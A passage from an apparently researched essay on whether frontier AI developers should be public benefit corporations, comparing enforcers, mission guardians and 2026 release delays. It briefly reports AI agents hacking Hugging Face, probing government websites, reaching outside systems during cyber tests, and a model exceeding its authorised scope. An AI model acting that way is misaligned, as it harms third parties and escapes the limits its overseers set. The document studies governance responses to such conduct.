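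A diversified investor in a PBC would not need McRitchie's theory, because section 365(a) already requires directors to weigh the interests of the people their company affects. The investor's other holdings would only be a motive for suing, so the ruling leaves such a suit possible. The directors could still invoke the safe harbor in their defense.

Meta's directors argued that their charter's exculpation clause protected them from damages. Laster answered that it would not have if McRitchie had been right about the law, because directors who deliberately pursued the wrong objective might have acted in bad faith. Section 365(c) generally prevents that conclusion at a PBC, so damages would be harder to win there.

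Laster also described how an ordinary corporation could adopt McRitchie's model voluntarily. Its charter could confine the company to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, limit the directors' powers, or rewrite their duties directly. He cited the PBC statute as a sign that Delaware would allow a charter to rewrite those duties. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) treats these options as a bonus in an opinion that otherwise refuses to force the model on anyone.

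A drafter should therefore consider an alternative to the PBC form. Alphabet, for example, could remain an ordinary corporation with a charter that requires its directors to weigh catastrophic risk to the public. Under section 368, the PBC rules do not apply to other corporations, so Alphabet's directors would have neither the safe harbor nor the special protection against findings of bad faith, and its shareholders would not need $2 million of stock to sue. The clause might then bind directors more tightly than PBC status would. The idea is untested, because Laster was describing what the law seems to permit, not ruling on an actual charter. The business judgment rule would also still protect most decisions.

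A motive may not be enough to produce a lawsuit either. The pension fund stands to save about $3 million, but it would pay its own lawyers, and every other investor would benefit too. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings prefer cases that end in a large payment, although Delaware courts can award fees for other results. Campaigners like McRitchie seem more likely to sue than big funds, as does a competitor that owns stock and wants a launch delayed.

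### Enforcers who are not shareholders

Someone who does not profit from the company might be more willing to enforce the duty. An attorney general has no shares to protect and can demand internal documents before suing, including emails that a shareholder would not get. Attorneys general already sue AI companies. In the week of Anthropic's listing, California sued OpenAI because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Attorneys general also supervise charities, and two of them used that power to negotiate commitments from OpenAI. That power does not cover developers that no charity controls, such as Anthropic.

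A 2002 case involving the chocolate maker Hershey shows what an attorney general can do and why people might worry about it. The charitable trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the company to diversify its investments. As Variant recounts, no shareholder vote stood in the way, but Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. He was running for governor at the time, and the sale was very unpopular in Hershey's home town. An attorney general with a broad power to enforce "the public benefit" could similarly sue an AI developer over its chatbot's political opinions. If all fifty states had the power, a developer might face incompatible views of the right balance. The statute could avoid much of this by giving the power to one office and limiting it to catastrophic risks.

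A specialised regulator could learn more than an attorney general because it could hire people who understand safety tests and receive results throughout development. It could also act before a release. But it would depend on the industry for expertise, and its staff might hope to work there later. An administration that wanted faster releases could appoint a regulator who never used the power. It is also unclear why a regulator able to judge a release should enforce a duty to balance interests rather than simply forbid the release.

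The people a model harms have the strongest reason to sue, but they usually know little about what the board knew. Their numbers are also a problem, because a frontier developer materially affects hundreds of millions of people who want different things. A hospital might sue because a model came out too early, while a patient might sue because a model that could speed up drug research came out too late. After an accident, the hospital can already seek compensation through an ordinary injury claim, so a right to sue over how the board balanced competing interests would add little. A right to petition the regulator and receive a reasoned answer by a deadline would give people some influence before a release without sending every disagreement to a judge.

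An independent auditor can see the company's tests and internal messages but cannot order the company to do anything, and the company usually pays for the audit. Delaware law makes outside checks optional, and companies that report on themselves have a poor record. Variant cites studies that found benefit corporations' reports were inconsistent and often missing, and notes that xAI never published the progress reports it owed while it was a benefit corporation.

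France requires outside checks on companies that choose a similar status. Since 2019, a French company has been able to call itself a *société à mission* (company with a mission) if its articles state a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives. A committee separate from the board, with at least one employee on it, monitors those objectives and reports every year. An independent body must also verify, generally every two years, whether the company is meeting them, and the company publishes the finding. If the finding is negative, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order the company to stop using the title.

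Danone, the food company, became the first large listed company to adopt the status in June 2020, with almost unanimous shareholder support. Nine months later, after activist investors complained about the company's financial performance, its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept its status, and neither the committee nor the verifier had any power over the board's decision. One dismissal is little evidence of whether verification improves a company's everyday conduct, but it suggests that investors can still change the company's direction by changing its management.

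The French sanction, loss of the title, would have to be changed to work in a mandate. A company that adopted the title voluntarily suffers some embarrassment when it loses it. But a frontier developer that the law requires to be a PBC would have to close, or at least stop its frontier research, if it lost that status. Courts would hesitate to impose that over a missed objective, so a mandate would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary bar on new releases.

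Italy relies on consumer protection law to enforce the duty. An Italian benefit company (*società benefit*), a form introduced in 2016, must balance shareholders' interests against a stated common benefit and publish a yearly report that uses an outside standard. If the company does not pursue the benefit, the national competition authority can investigate and fine it under the rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices, without having to prove that directors breached a duty to shareholders. But the law gave the authority no extra funding for this work, and it is far better known for ordinary consumer cases than for policing benefit companies.

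In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could try something similar without a change to corporate law, because it can already act against companies that deceive consumers. The company would need to have made a promise specific enough to be proven false, such as a promise to release no model without an outside evaluator's approval. Anthropic's broad mission statement is probably not specific enough.

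| Enforcer | Power | Information | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders | Can seek damages for the company or an order against the board | Mostly minutes and board papers | No wish to reduce profits; suits by competitors |
| Attorney general | Can seek penalties or a court order, if the statute allows | Can demand internal documents | Political lawsuits |
| Regulator | Can act before a release, if the statute allows | Can require test results continuously | Dependence on the industry or the administration |
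| Affected people | None under Delaware's balancing duty; ordinary injury claims remain | Know their own injuries, but little about the board | Huge numbers of conflicting suits |
| Independent auditor | Can publish a finding | Can inspect tests and internal messages, if the statute requires access | Dependence on the company's fees |

The auditor and the regulator complement each other best, since the auditor has access to the company and the regulator can act on the auditor's findings. A mandate could require the auditor to send its findings to the board and the regulator at least thirty days before a major release. The regulator, not the developer, should choose the auditor, and an industry levy could pay the fee. If the findings included an unresolved warning of catastrophic harm, the regulator could ask a court to delay the release. Shareholders could sue only if the regulator had done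 nothing by a fixed date. This would guard against a passive regulator and make it harder for competitors to interfere.

In the invented case, the regulator would have learned of the testers' 5% estimate a month before launch and could have gone to court before then. But the judge could have done little if the statute kept Delaware's safe harbor.

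## Deciding who chooses the directors

Delaware's balancing duty would let the hypothetical board either release its model or wait, so the outcome depends on who the directors are. Replacing two of the five directors who voted for release with more cautious people would have delayed the release.

Shareholders elect the directors of a PBC unless its charter says otherwise, so they can vote out directors who refuse to release a model because of a safety report. The new directors can then read the same report and release the model without breaching any duty.

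At many technology companies, the founders hold most of the shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually gives founders most of the votes. SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If a mandate made SpaceX a PBC and changed nothing else, Musk would presumably still choose the directors who decide how much weight to give the public's interests.

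OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a mission guardian, a person or body outside the ordinary shareholders with power over the board to protect the company's mission. A mandate could require every developer to have one, but the two companies' arrangements differ in who can remove the guardian.

### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its nonprofit kept control of the new PBC and became the OpenAI Foundation. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who criticise such arrangements in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), write that the foundation appoints every director of the PBC and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any action by the PBC "relating to safety and security".

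The PBC's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters, and may put the mission ahead of profit on other matters. They could still argue that an early release served the mission, but the committee could disagree and stop the release without going to court.

OpenAI's foundation is a weaker check than its powers suggest because it has appointed all but one of its own directors to the PBC's board. Mostly the same people would therefore make the PBC's decisions and review them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that some separation between a foundation's directors and a company's management helps keep the management from putting profit first. If a mandate copied OpenAI's structure, it should require most members of the safety committee to have no seat on the company's board and no stock in the company.

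The foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so the states are the main outside check on them. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, according to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. An attorney general could therefore sue the foundation's directors if the foundation let the PBC put profit first on a safety question. For developers that no charity controls, a statute would have to give a named official an equivalent power and let that official ask a court to restore the terms. The statute should also require notice, perhaps sixty days, before a company changes who appoints its directors or what its safety committee can block.

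Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, accepts that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but argues that it "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that add a public purpose to the pursuit of profit, but OpenAI started with a mission and used the form to make profit legitimate. The protection meant for directors who sacrifice profit for the mission now also covers directors who do the opposite. Exculpation spares them from damages for the decisions Goldblatt thinks most need policing.

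Goldblatt thinks even a stricter PBC law would miss the largest risks. A government might demand something that no private company can refuse, an executive might act without consulting the board, or commercial pressure might build for years without reaching a formal checkpoint. This last risk seems the easiest for a drafter to overlook. A safety committee that can only block releases brought to it cannot stop managers from trimming the testers' computing budget every quarter until the testers no longer find the problems they would once have reported. A mandate could give the committee a say over that budget too.

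The rule about ignoring investors partly answers Goldblatt's complaint that courts have no benchmark, since a judge could at least ask whether directors had considered profit. But the rule applies only to safety and security matters, and somebody has to decide which matters qualify. A company could describe a smaller testing budget as an ordinary financial decision. Goldblatt sees some value in the structure because it can make failures visible and damaging enough for outsiders to respond.

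### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides the choice of directors between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's design insulates trustees from financial interest in the company. The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which has no expiry date and lets it elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. As NDTV Profit points out, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It could, however, appoint directors who would.

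The trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another. Lichtenberg reported that in October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic told investors that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four is known mainly for work on it. The newsletter thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Such a body may be able to catch a conflict of interest, but its trustees would have to rely heavily on others' advice to judge a disputed test result.

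The trust can also lose its majority through a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board shortly before the company went public. The trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. Its directors therefore made up only half of the sitting board, and the chief executive could break a tie. A mandate should let a guardian's remaining directors cast the vote of any empty seat until the guardian fills it.

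The founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single share of Class F stock, held by a company they own together. Those votes count in the election of every director the trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot dilute them. Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express, and a majority decides. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

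After that, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, KSL reports. An outsider who bought most of the stock would then need more than one annual election to replace all the directors elected by shareholders.

For now, the trust and the founders can check each other if either wants Anthropic to give up PBC status. The board would have to propose the change, and the trust chooses most of the directors. The founders have enough votes to block it. If the trust and the founders agreed on the change, the public shareholders could not stop them.

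The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. The company then asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Until the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one. Under the new structure, the founders can outvote everyone else on every seat the trust does not fill.

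The listing may also have changed who can overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter write that before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They call this power a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". Anthropic had not published its full details, and loops found no such power in the company's charter, which let shareholders convert the trust's share into common stock only with the trust's consent. The kill switch therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

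thezvi reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain limited matters. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the people who run the company can now override the body that is supposed to watch them. Outside investors may have less say than they had under the old failsafe.

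A mandate that relies on a trust should make the company publish the trust agreement, including the removal clause, which should specify whose votes count. Suppose the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and ending the trust requires two-thirds. If the founders' votes count, they need only about a third of the remaining votes. If their votes are excluded, they need two-thirds of the remaining votes, and the outcome depends mostly on outside investors.

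### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The usual worry about guardians is that they will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reliably reward or punish them for how they pursue it. Such guardians could harm both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

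When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the subsidiary with a partly independent board. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, and independent directors, who elected their own successors, held the other nine. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably found inconsistent with that integrity.

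The arrangement lasted about twenty years without a public fight. By the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever backed down after the board objected that the closure would violate the social mission.

The arrangement ended because of a dispute over sales in Israel, where a local company had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s. The independent directors wanted to stop sales beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The licensee apparently could not do this while still selling inside them, because Israeli law prohibits companies from refusing customers because of their location. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The board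 had not wanted this promise in the announcement, and it sent its own statement to NBC.

Several American states sold their Unilever securities, consumers organised counterboycotts, and the directors and Unilever went to court against each other. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the territories, where the directors had tried to end sales. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025.

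Fried and Reiter note that Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. But a company that large can lose billions for many reasons, so the timing does not show how much of the loss the dispute caused. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The case can support the opposite conclusion about guardians' power. The governing documents gave the directors authority over the brand, but Unilever overrode them and the sales continued. If the directors had held a veto they could enforce quickly, they might have ended the sales, though perhaps with even more harm to Unilever.

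It also shows the danger of a vague mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors went beyond their mandate, because the company's historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to certain ingredients, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". A mission to benefit humanity might cover almost any political cause, so it could tempt a guardian at an AI developer in the same way. A mandate could limit the guardian to catastrophic risks from the company's models.

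Their other example is OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman, apparently partly over safety, then reversed the decision after most employees threatened to leave. Fried and Reiter found only two companies, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, that had both this kind of conflict and guardians whom investors could not remove. Novo Nordisk and Hershey also have controlling foundations or trusts, but with missions that largely match investors' interests. Two bad outcomes are a good reason for caution but too few to estimate how often such guardians fail.

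### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter expect companies that install guardians in the future to include a kill switch, as Anthropic did. The threat of removal should discourage guardians from acting recklessly, and investors can use the kill switch if it does not. But they acknowledge that a kill switch makes guardians less able to protect society and more likely to do too little. They also say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians fully insulated from investors. Their preference for removable guardians is therefore mostly advice for investors.

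They argue that guardians at one or two companies do little good, because competitors without guardians will take the profitable opportunities those companies turn down. This point favours a mandate, since a law requiring guardians at every frontier developer would reduce the problem, at least among the developers it reached.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that pressure for profit is a greater concern than overactive guardians. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to groups with even more power, which it calls "superstakeholders". Employees with stock want the company's value to rise, and they can cripple the company by leaving. The chapter reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, reaching the higher figure in a February 2024 sale that let employees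 cash in some of their shares. Cloud suppliers that own stock have similar power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

The chapter does not attribute this drift towards profit to a kill switch. OpenAI's directors faced no kill switch in 2023, and employees and Microsoft still forced them to give way. Making guardians permanent would therefore not be enough to protect the mission. But a kill switch gives people who want more profit another way to get it. If, as thezvi believes, employees can help overrule Anthropic's trust, they would have that power as well as the power to pressure directors.

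The chapter also points out an imbalance in who can sue Anthropic's trustees. The company's legal advisers say the company can sue them, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Those shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous and profitable release. Almost all the pressure on a trustee therefore favours releasing the model.

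Changing how employees are paid might reduce that pressure at its source. The chapter suggests granting them more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen, with an outside body like Anthropic's trust judging the results. It also considers paying employees in cash instead of stock, using money raised from bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. But safety is hard to measure, some harms may appear long after a three-year award has paid out, and few investors want bonds that might never be repaid.

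How much a kill switch weakens a guardian depends on the size of the decision. The hypothetical three-month delay costs $1.2 billion, less than 0.1% of the company's $1.3 trillion value. Investors would be unlikely to organise a supermajority over that, so a removable guardian could probably insist on the delay. They would have much more reason to organise one over a halt that cost the company a fifth of its value, or $260 billion. A removable guardian would be weakest in a decision of that size, when the danger to the public might also be greatest. A permanent guardian could order the halt whether its evidence was good or bad.

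The law could take a middle course by letting investors ask a court to remove a guardian for acting in bad faith or outside the mission, but not for costing them money. The regulator could have the same right when a guardian ignores serious warnings, which would also discourage guardians from doing too little. Someone other than the investors should choose the replacement. Otherwise, investors could remove an independent guardian for a good reason and install an obedient one.

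The law could also limit the damage an overactive guardian can do by letting guardians delay a release for ninety days and protect the safety budget, but leaving the chief executive's job to the rest of the board. Employees are less likely to resign en masse over a delayed release than over the firing of a popular chief executive. But a chief executive who keeps misleading the board would be harder to remove.

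### Directors chosen by workers or the public

Warren's bill would require that employees elect two-fifths of the board. Those directors would have to answer to people who know the company well and who may learn that managers have ignored a warning long before a trustee does. But employees who own stock might elect directors who would protect its value, as the 2023 crisis at OpenAI suggests. With only two-fifths of the seats, the employees' directors would also need other directors' votes to block anything.

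A drafter could bar worker directors from owning the company's stock, though the employees who elect them would still own it. Another approach could draw on the Class E votes that thezvi describes, since employees who have promised their shares to charity have less personal wealth at stake. They might still want the share price to rise for the charity's sake. More directly, a drafter could let the safety staff elect one director by themselves. That director would probably be outvoted on most issues but could make sure that the board saw the testers' findings.

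Under El-Sayed's plan, publicly appointed directors would hold a majority of the seats. Voters or officials could replace them, which would address Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians are accountable to nobody. But these directors would be only as cautious as whoever appointed them. Government appointees would also find it hard to resist the government demands that Goldblatt worries about. If voters chose the directors, developers could spend heavily on the campaigns, and most voters would know little about the candidates.

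Splitting the appointments among several public bodies would make it harder for one administration to control the board. Giving directors fixed, overlapping terms and allowing their removal only for misconduct would also help. Investors would still object that the government had taken control of their company, and they would have a stronger case than if the government had only required the company to be a PBC.

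| Who chooses the directors | Who can replace the people choosing | Most likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders of an ordinary PBC | Nobody, though they can sell their shares | Directors favour profit |
| OpenAI's foundation | The foundation's own directors | Directors supervise themselves, or act rashly |
| Anthropic's trust, for most seats | The trustees; perhaps founders and employees together | Trustees give way to the company's insiders |
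| Employees | Nobody, though the workforce changes | Employees protect the value of their stock |
| Public officials | Voters | Directors follow the administration's wishes |

A smaller public role might avoid some of these problems. Public bodies could appoint an outside safety committee and leave shareholders to elect the board. The committee would receive the testers' unresolved warnings and could delay a release while the regulator decided whether to go to court. Its members would not need stock or a vote on the company's other business, so investors would lose much less control than under El-Sayed's plan. The committee could work as easily at an ordinary corporation as at a PBC if the statute required the board to obey it.

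## Judging whether the form changes releases or safety spending

Most of the safeguards described so far could also work at an ordinary corporation, so the case for requiring the PBC form depends on whether PBCs decide differently from ordinary companies about releasing models or paying for safety. The best evidence would be a decision that cost shareholders money, that the directors would not have made under an ordinary charter, and that a similar company without the form did not make. None of the well-known delays and pauses of 2026 clearly meets all three conditions.

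The condition about the charter is the hardest to meet. The business judgment rule lets an ordinary board delay a model's release for almost any sensible reason, so a delay at a PBC rarely shows that the decision depended on the company being a PBC. Board minutes showing that a director changed their vote because of the public benefit would be much better evidence, as would legal advice that an ordinary board could not have made the same decision.

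A single delayed release is also weak evidence that the form matters. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Suppose also that after a serious warning, all boards delay half the time if the form doesn't matter, while PBC boards delay 60% of the time if it does. Seeing one PBC board delay after such a warning should raise the regulator's estimate only from 50% to about 55%.

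A company may make a sacrifice for safety without making anyone safer. Jesse Fried, a critic of mission guardians, made this point to Fortune (2026) about the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023, before the company became a PBC. Altman returned, the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats, and leading safety researchers left. Fried thinks the attempt to protect safety seems to have harmed it. Anyone judging a PBC's sacrifice should therefore look at what happened afterwards as well as what the company gave up.

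### Research on benefit companies

Most research on PBCs is about whether investors will fund them. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied venture capital investment to address a dispute over whether the form was a framework for reforming capitalism or a cover for ordinary profit-seeking. They found that PBCs were gaining acceptance as investments that could earn a reasonable return, but thought PBC status might be a secondary factor in investors' decisions. They also expected investment to stay concentrated in small, new firms for some time, a forecast that no longer holds given the size of Anthropic and OpenAI.

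*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) used much more data. It matched every PBC registered in Delaware through the end of 2024, more than 6,000, with records of venture capital investments. Within three years of their founding, 11.2% of PBC startups raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of ordinary Delaware startups. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for industry, founding year and home state, and when they left out funds dedicated to social impact. The PBCs raised about as much per investment as ordinary startups and did at least as well when their investors cashed out.

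Chen and Mezzanotti attribute the gap mainly to investors who wanted to fund companies with a mission. Among startups that converted to the form and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted after their first investment. Venture investors can usually veto a conversion, so they evidently did not mind it. Funds with stated social aims were more likely to back PBCs, and investment fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering social and environmental factors. These last two patterns would make little sense if the form were simply a better way to run a business.

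These results weaken the fear that PBC status would cut a developer off from capital. They provide almost no evidence about how PBCs behave, because a startup could raise money and sell itself at a good price while ignoring its mission. Chen and Mezzanotti write that there is "no guarantee" that a PBC will operate differently from a standard corporation.

Benefit reports should reveal more about companies' conduct, but the studies that Variant cites found them inconsistent and often missing. Even if every company complied fully, researchers would mostly have companies' assessments of themselves.

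*The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (Aguirre, 2025) describes a startup called Plum that raised money from both socially minded and traditional investors, earned a B Corp certificate, became a PBC and took several other steps to show its social commitment. It is also hard to tell how much the legal form influenced those other steps, because the certificate, the investors and the people who had wanted all of these things in the first place may have influenced them too.

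### Delays and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's most important change that year came in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The PBC form did not prevent this change. One could defend the change as serving the mission, since a pause might let a less careful rival take the lead, but an ordinary company could have given the same reason.

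Anthropic did slow some of its work later in the year. Four of its models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises because an outside testing environment had internet access it should not have had. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training. Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft.

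Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure gives a rough idea of what that month cost. The company spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a month. If the delay left a tenth of that capacity idle, it wasted about $150 million, but it wasted almost nothing if engineers used the computers for something else. Lost sales could matter more, because models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But a company can sometimes make up a lost month before the model reaches customers. Protecting trade secrets also serves shareholders, so an ordinary board would have had a good commercial reason for the delay.

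Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came when it refused to remove some of its models' guardrails, as the Trump administration had wanted it to do. The Pentagon responded by deeming the company a supply-chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic took the dispute seriously enough to include the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The refusal meets the condition about cost better than a short training delay does. It is still unclear whether the form mattered, since the same founders might have refused under any charter and hoped that other customers would admire them for it.

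OpenAI also paused some of its training after its agents caused trouble. In August, after the agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites.

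OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says this was because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision resembles the hypothetical board's, except that OpenAI chose to wait. OpenAI may have lost less than a whole product, because its earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available and thezvi was already looking ahead to a 6.2 version by the time of Anthropic's filing.

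Meta's example is awkward for supporters of a mandate because Meta is an ordinary corporation, yet its directors evidently felt free to hold a model back. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He made the remark while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

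Google's record is harder to interpret. It limited initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). About a month later, thezvi described Argon as still in an evaluation period. Google may have been cautious, but companies also limit launches when they are short of computing capacity.

| Developer | Legal form | Decision | Reported reason | Visible cost | Source |
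| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC | Dropped its pledge to pause | Avoiding a slowdown that rivals might not match | None; the change avoided a possible cost | Semafor |
| Anthropic | PBC | Suspended some tests and higher-risk training | Models got into outside systems | Lost training time | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delayed initial training of a model | Protection against theft | More than a month | The Indian Express |
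| Anthropic | PBC | Refused to remove guardrails | Caution about its technology | Pentagon deemed it a supply-chain risk | Tom's Hardware |
| OpenAI | PBC | Paused some training in August and September | Agents attacked or probed outside systems | Two weeks of some training in August, more in September | Axios; Associated Press |
| OpenAI | PBC | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | An October launch | Reuters |
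| Meta | Ordinary company | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | A later launch | ETV Bharat |
| Google | Ordinary company | Limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon | Evaluation period | Possibly some early sales | Business Today; thezvi |

The reported reasons for these decisions concern security, control of the models and competition, not the company's legal form. Directors may have discussed legal form in private, but there is no public evidence that PBC status influenced any of these decisions.

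### What Anthropic told investors

Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors that its public-benefit purpose might cost them money. According to Yeni Şafak, it also said that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that the company might have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense". But Anthropic also told investors that it had to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue.

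Companies preparing to sell shares usually list every risk they can think of, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so these warnings may not be reliable forecasts. An investor who loses money can sue over a risk the company left out. The warning about the mission therefore protects Anthropic if its board gives up profit for the public's sake, but it does not commit the board to doing so.

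Anthropic similarly does not promise that it will succeed. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counts 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and quotes the sentence "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The column suggests that readers may admire the goal without relying on it.

Anthropic's position on slowing down alone is more informative, because it applies directly to the hypothetical board whose competitor is about to launch. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the rest of the plan has to apply across the industry. On the same reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI,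 and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. thezvi also thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

This fits the change in February better than it fits the month's delay in training. Anthropic seems willing to accept limited delays for specific problems, such as a security gap it knows how to close. It has given investors much less reason to expect a long pause while competitors continue. An ordinary company worried about theft and lawsuits might take the same position.

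### What the companies spend on safety

Spending would be easier to compare than release decisions if the companies reported it the same way. The figures reporters took from Anthropic's prospectus mostly cover computing, which cost the company 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Neither The Indian Express nor the Los Angeles Times gives a total for safety spending.

Two of Anthropic's financial commitments could be mistaken for measures of safety spending, but neither shows how much computing its model testers get. The company committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The Associated Press reports that it has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. A 5% stake would be worth about $65 billion at the $1.3 trillion valuation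 after Anthropic's listing.

OpenAI's foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. The announcement did not say how much each would receive. The money belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so it reflects the foundation's large stake in the company more than the balancing duty of the PBC's directors. Meta, an ordinary corporation, has also publicised a safety figure, the $5 billion mentioned in McRitchie's lawsuit, though that concerned its social networks.

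Even an honestly reported safety budget would depend on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, including $200 million on testing for dangerous capabilities and $800 million on teaching models to follow instructions. Its safety share is 2% if only the testing counts and 10% if both do. The company could report five times the share by switching to the broader definition, without running any new experiments. Bills that would require a minimum safety share have the same problem.

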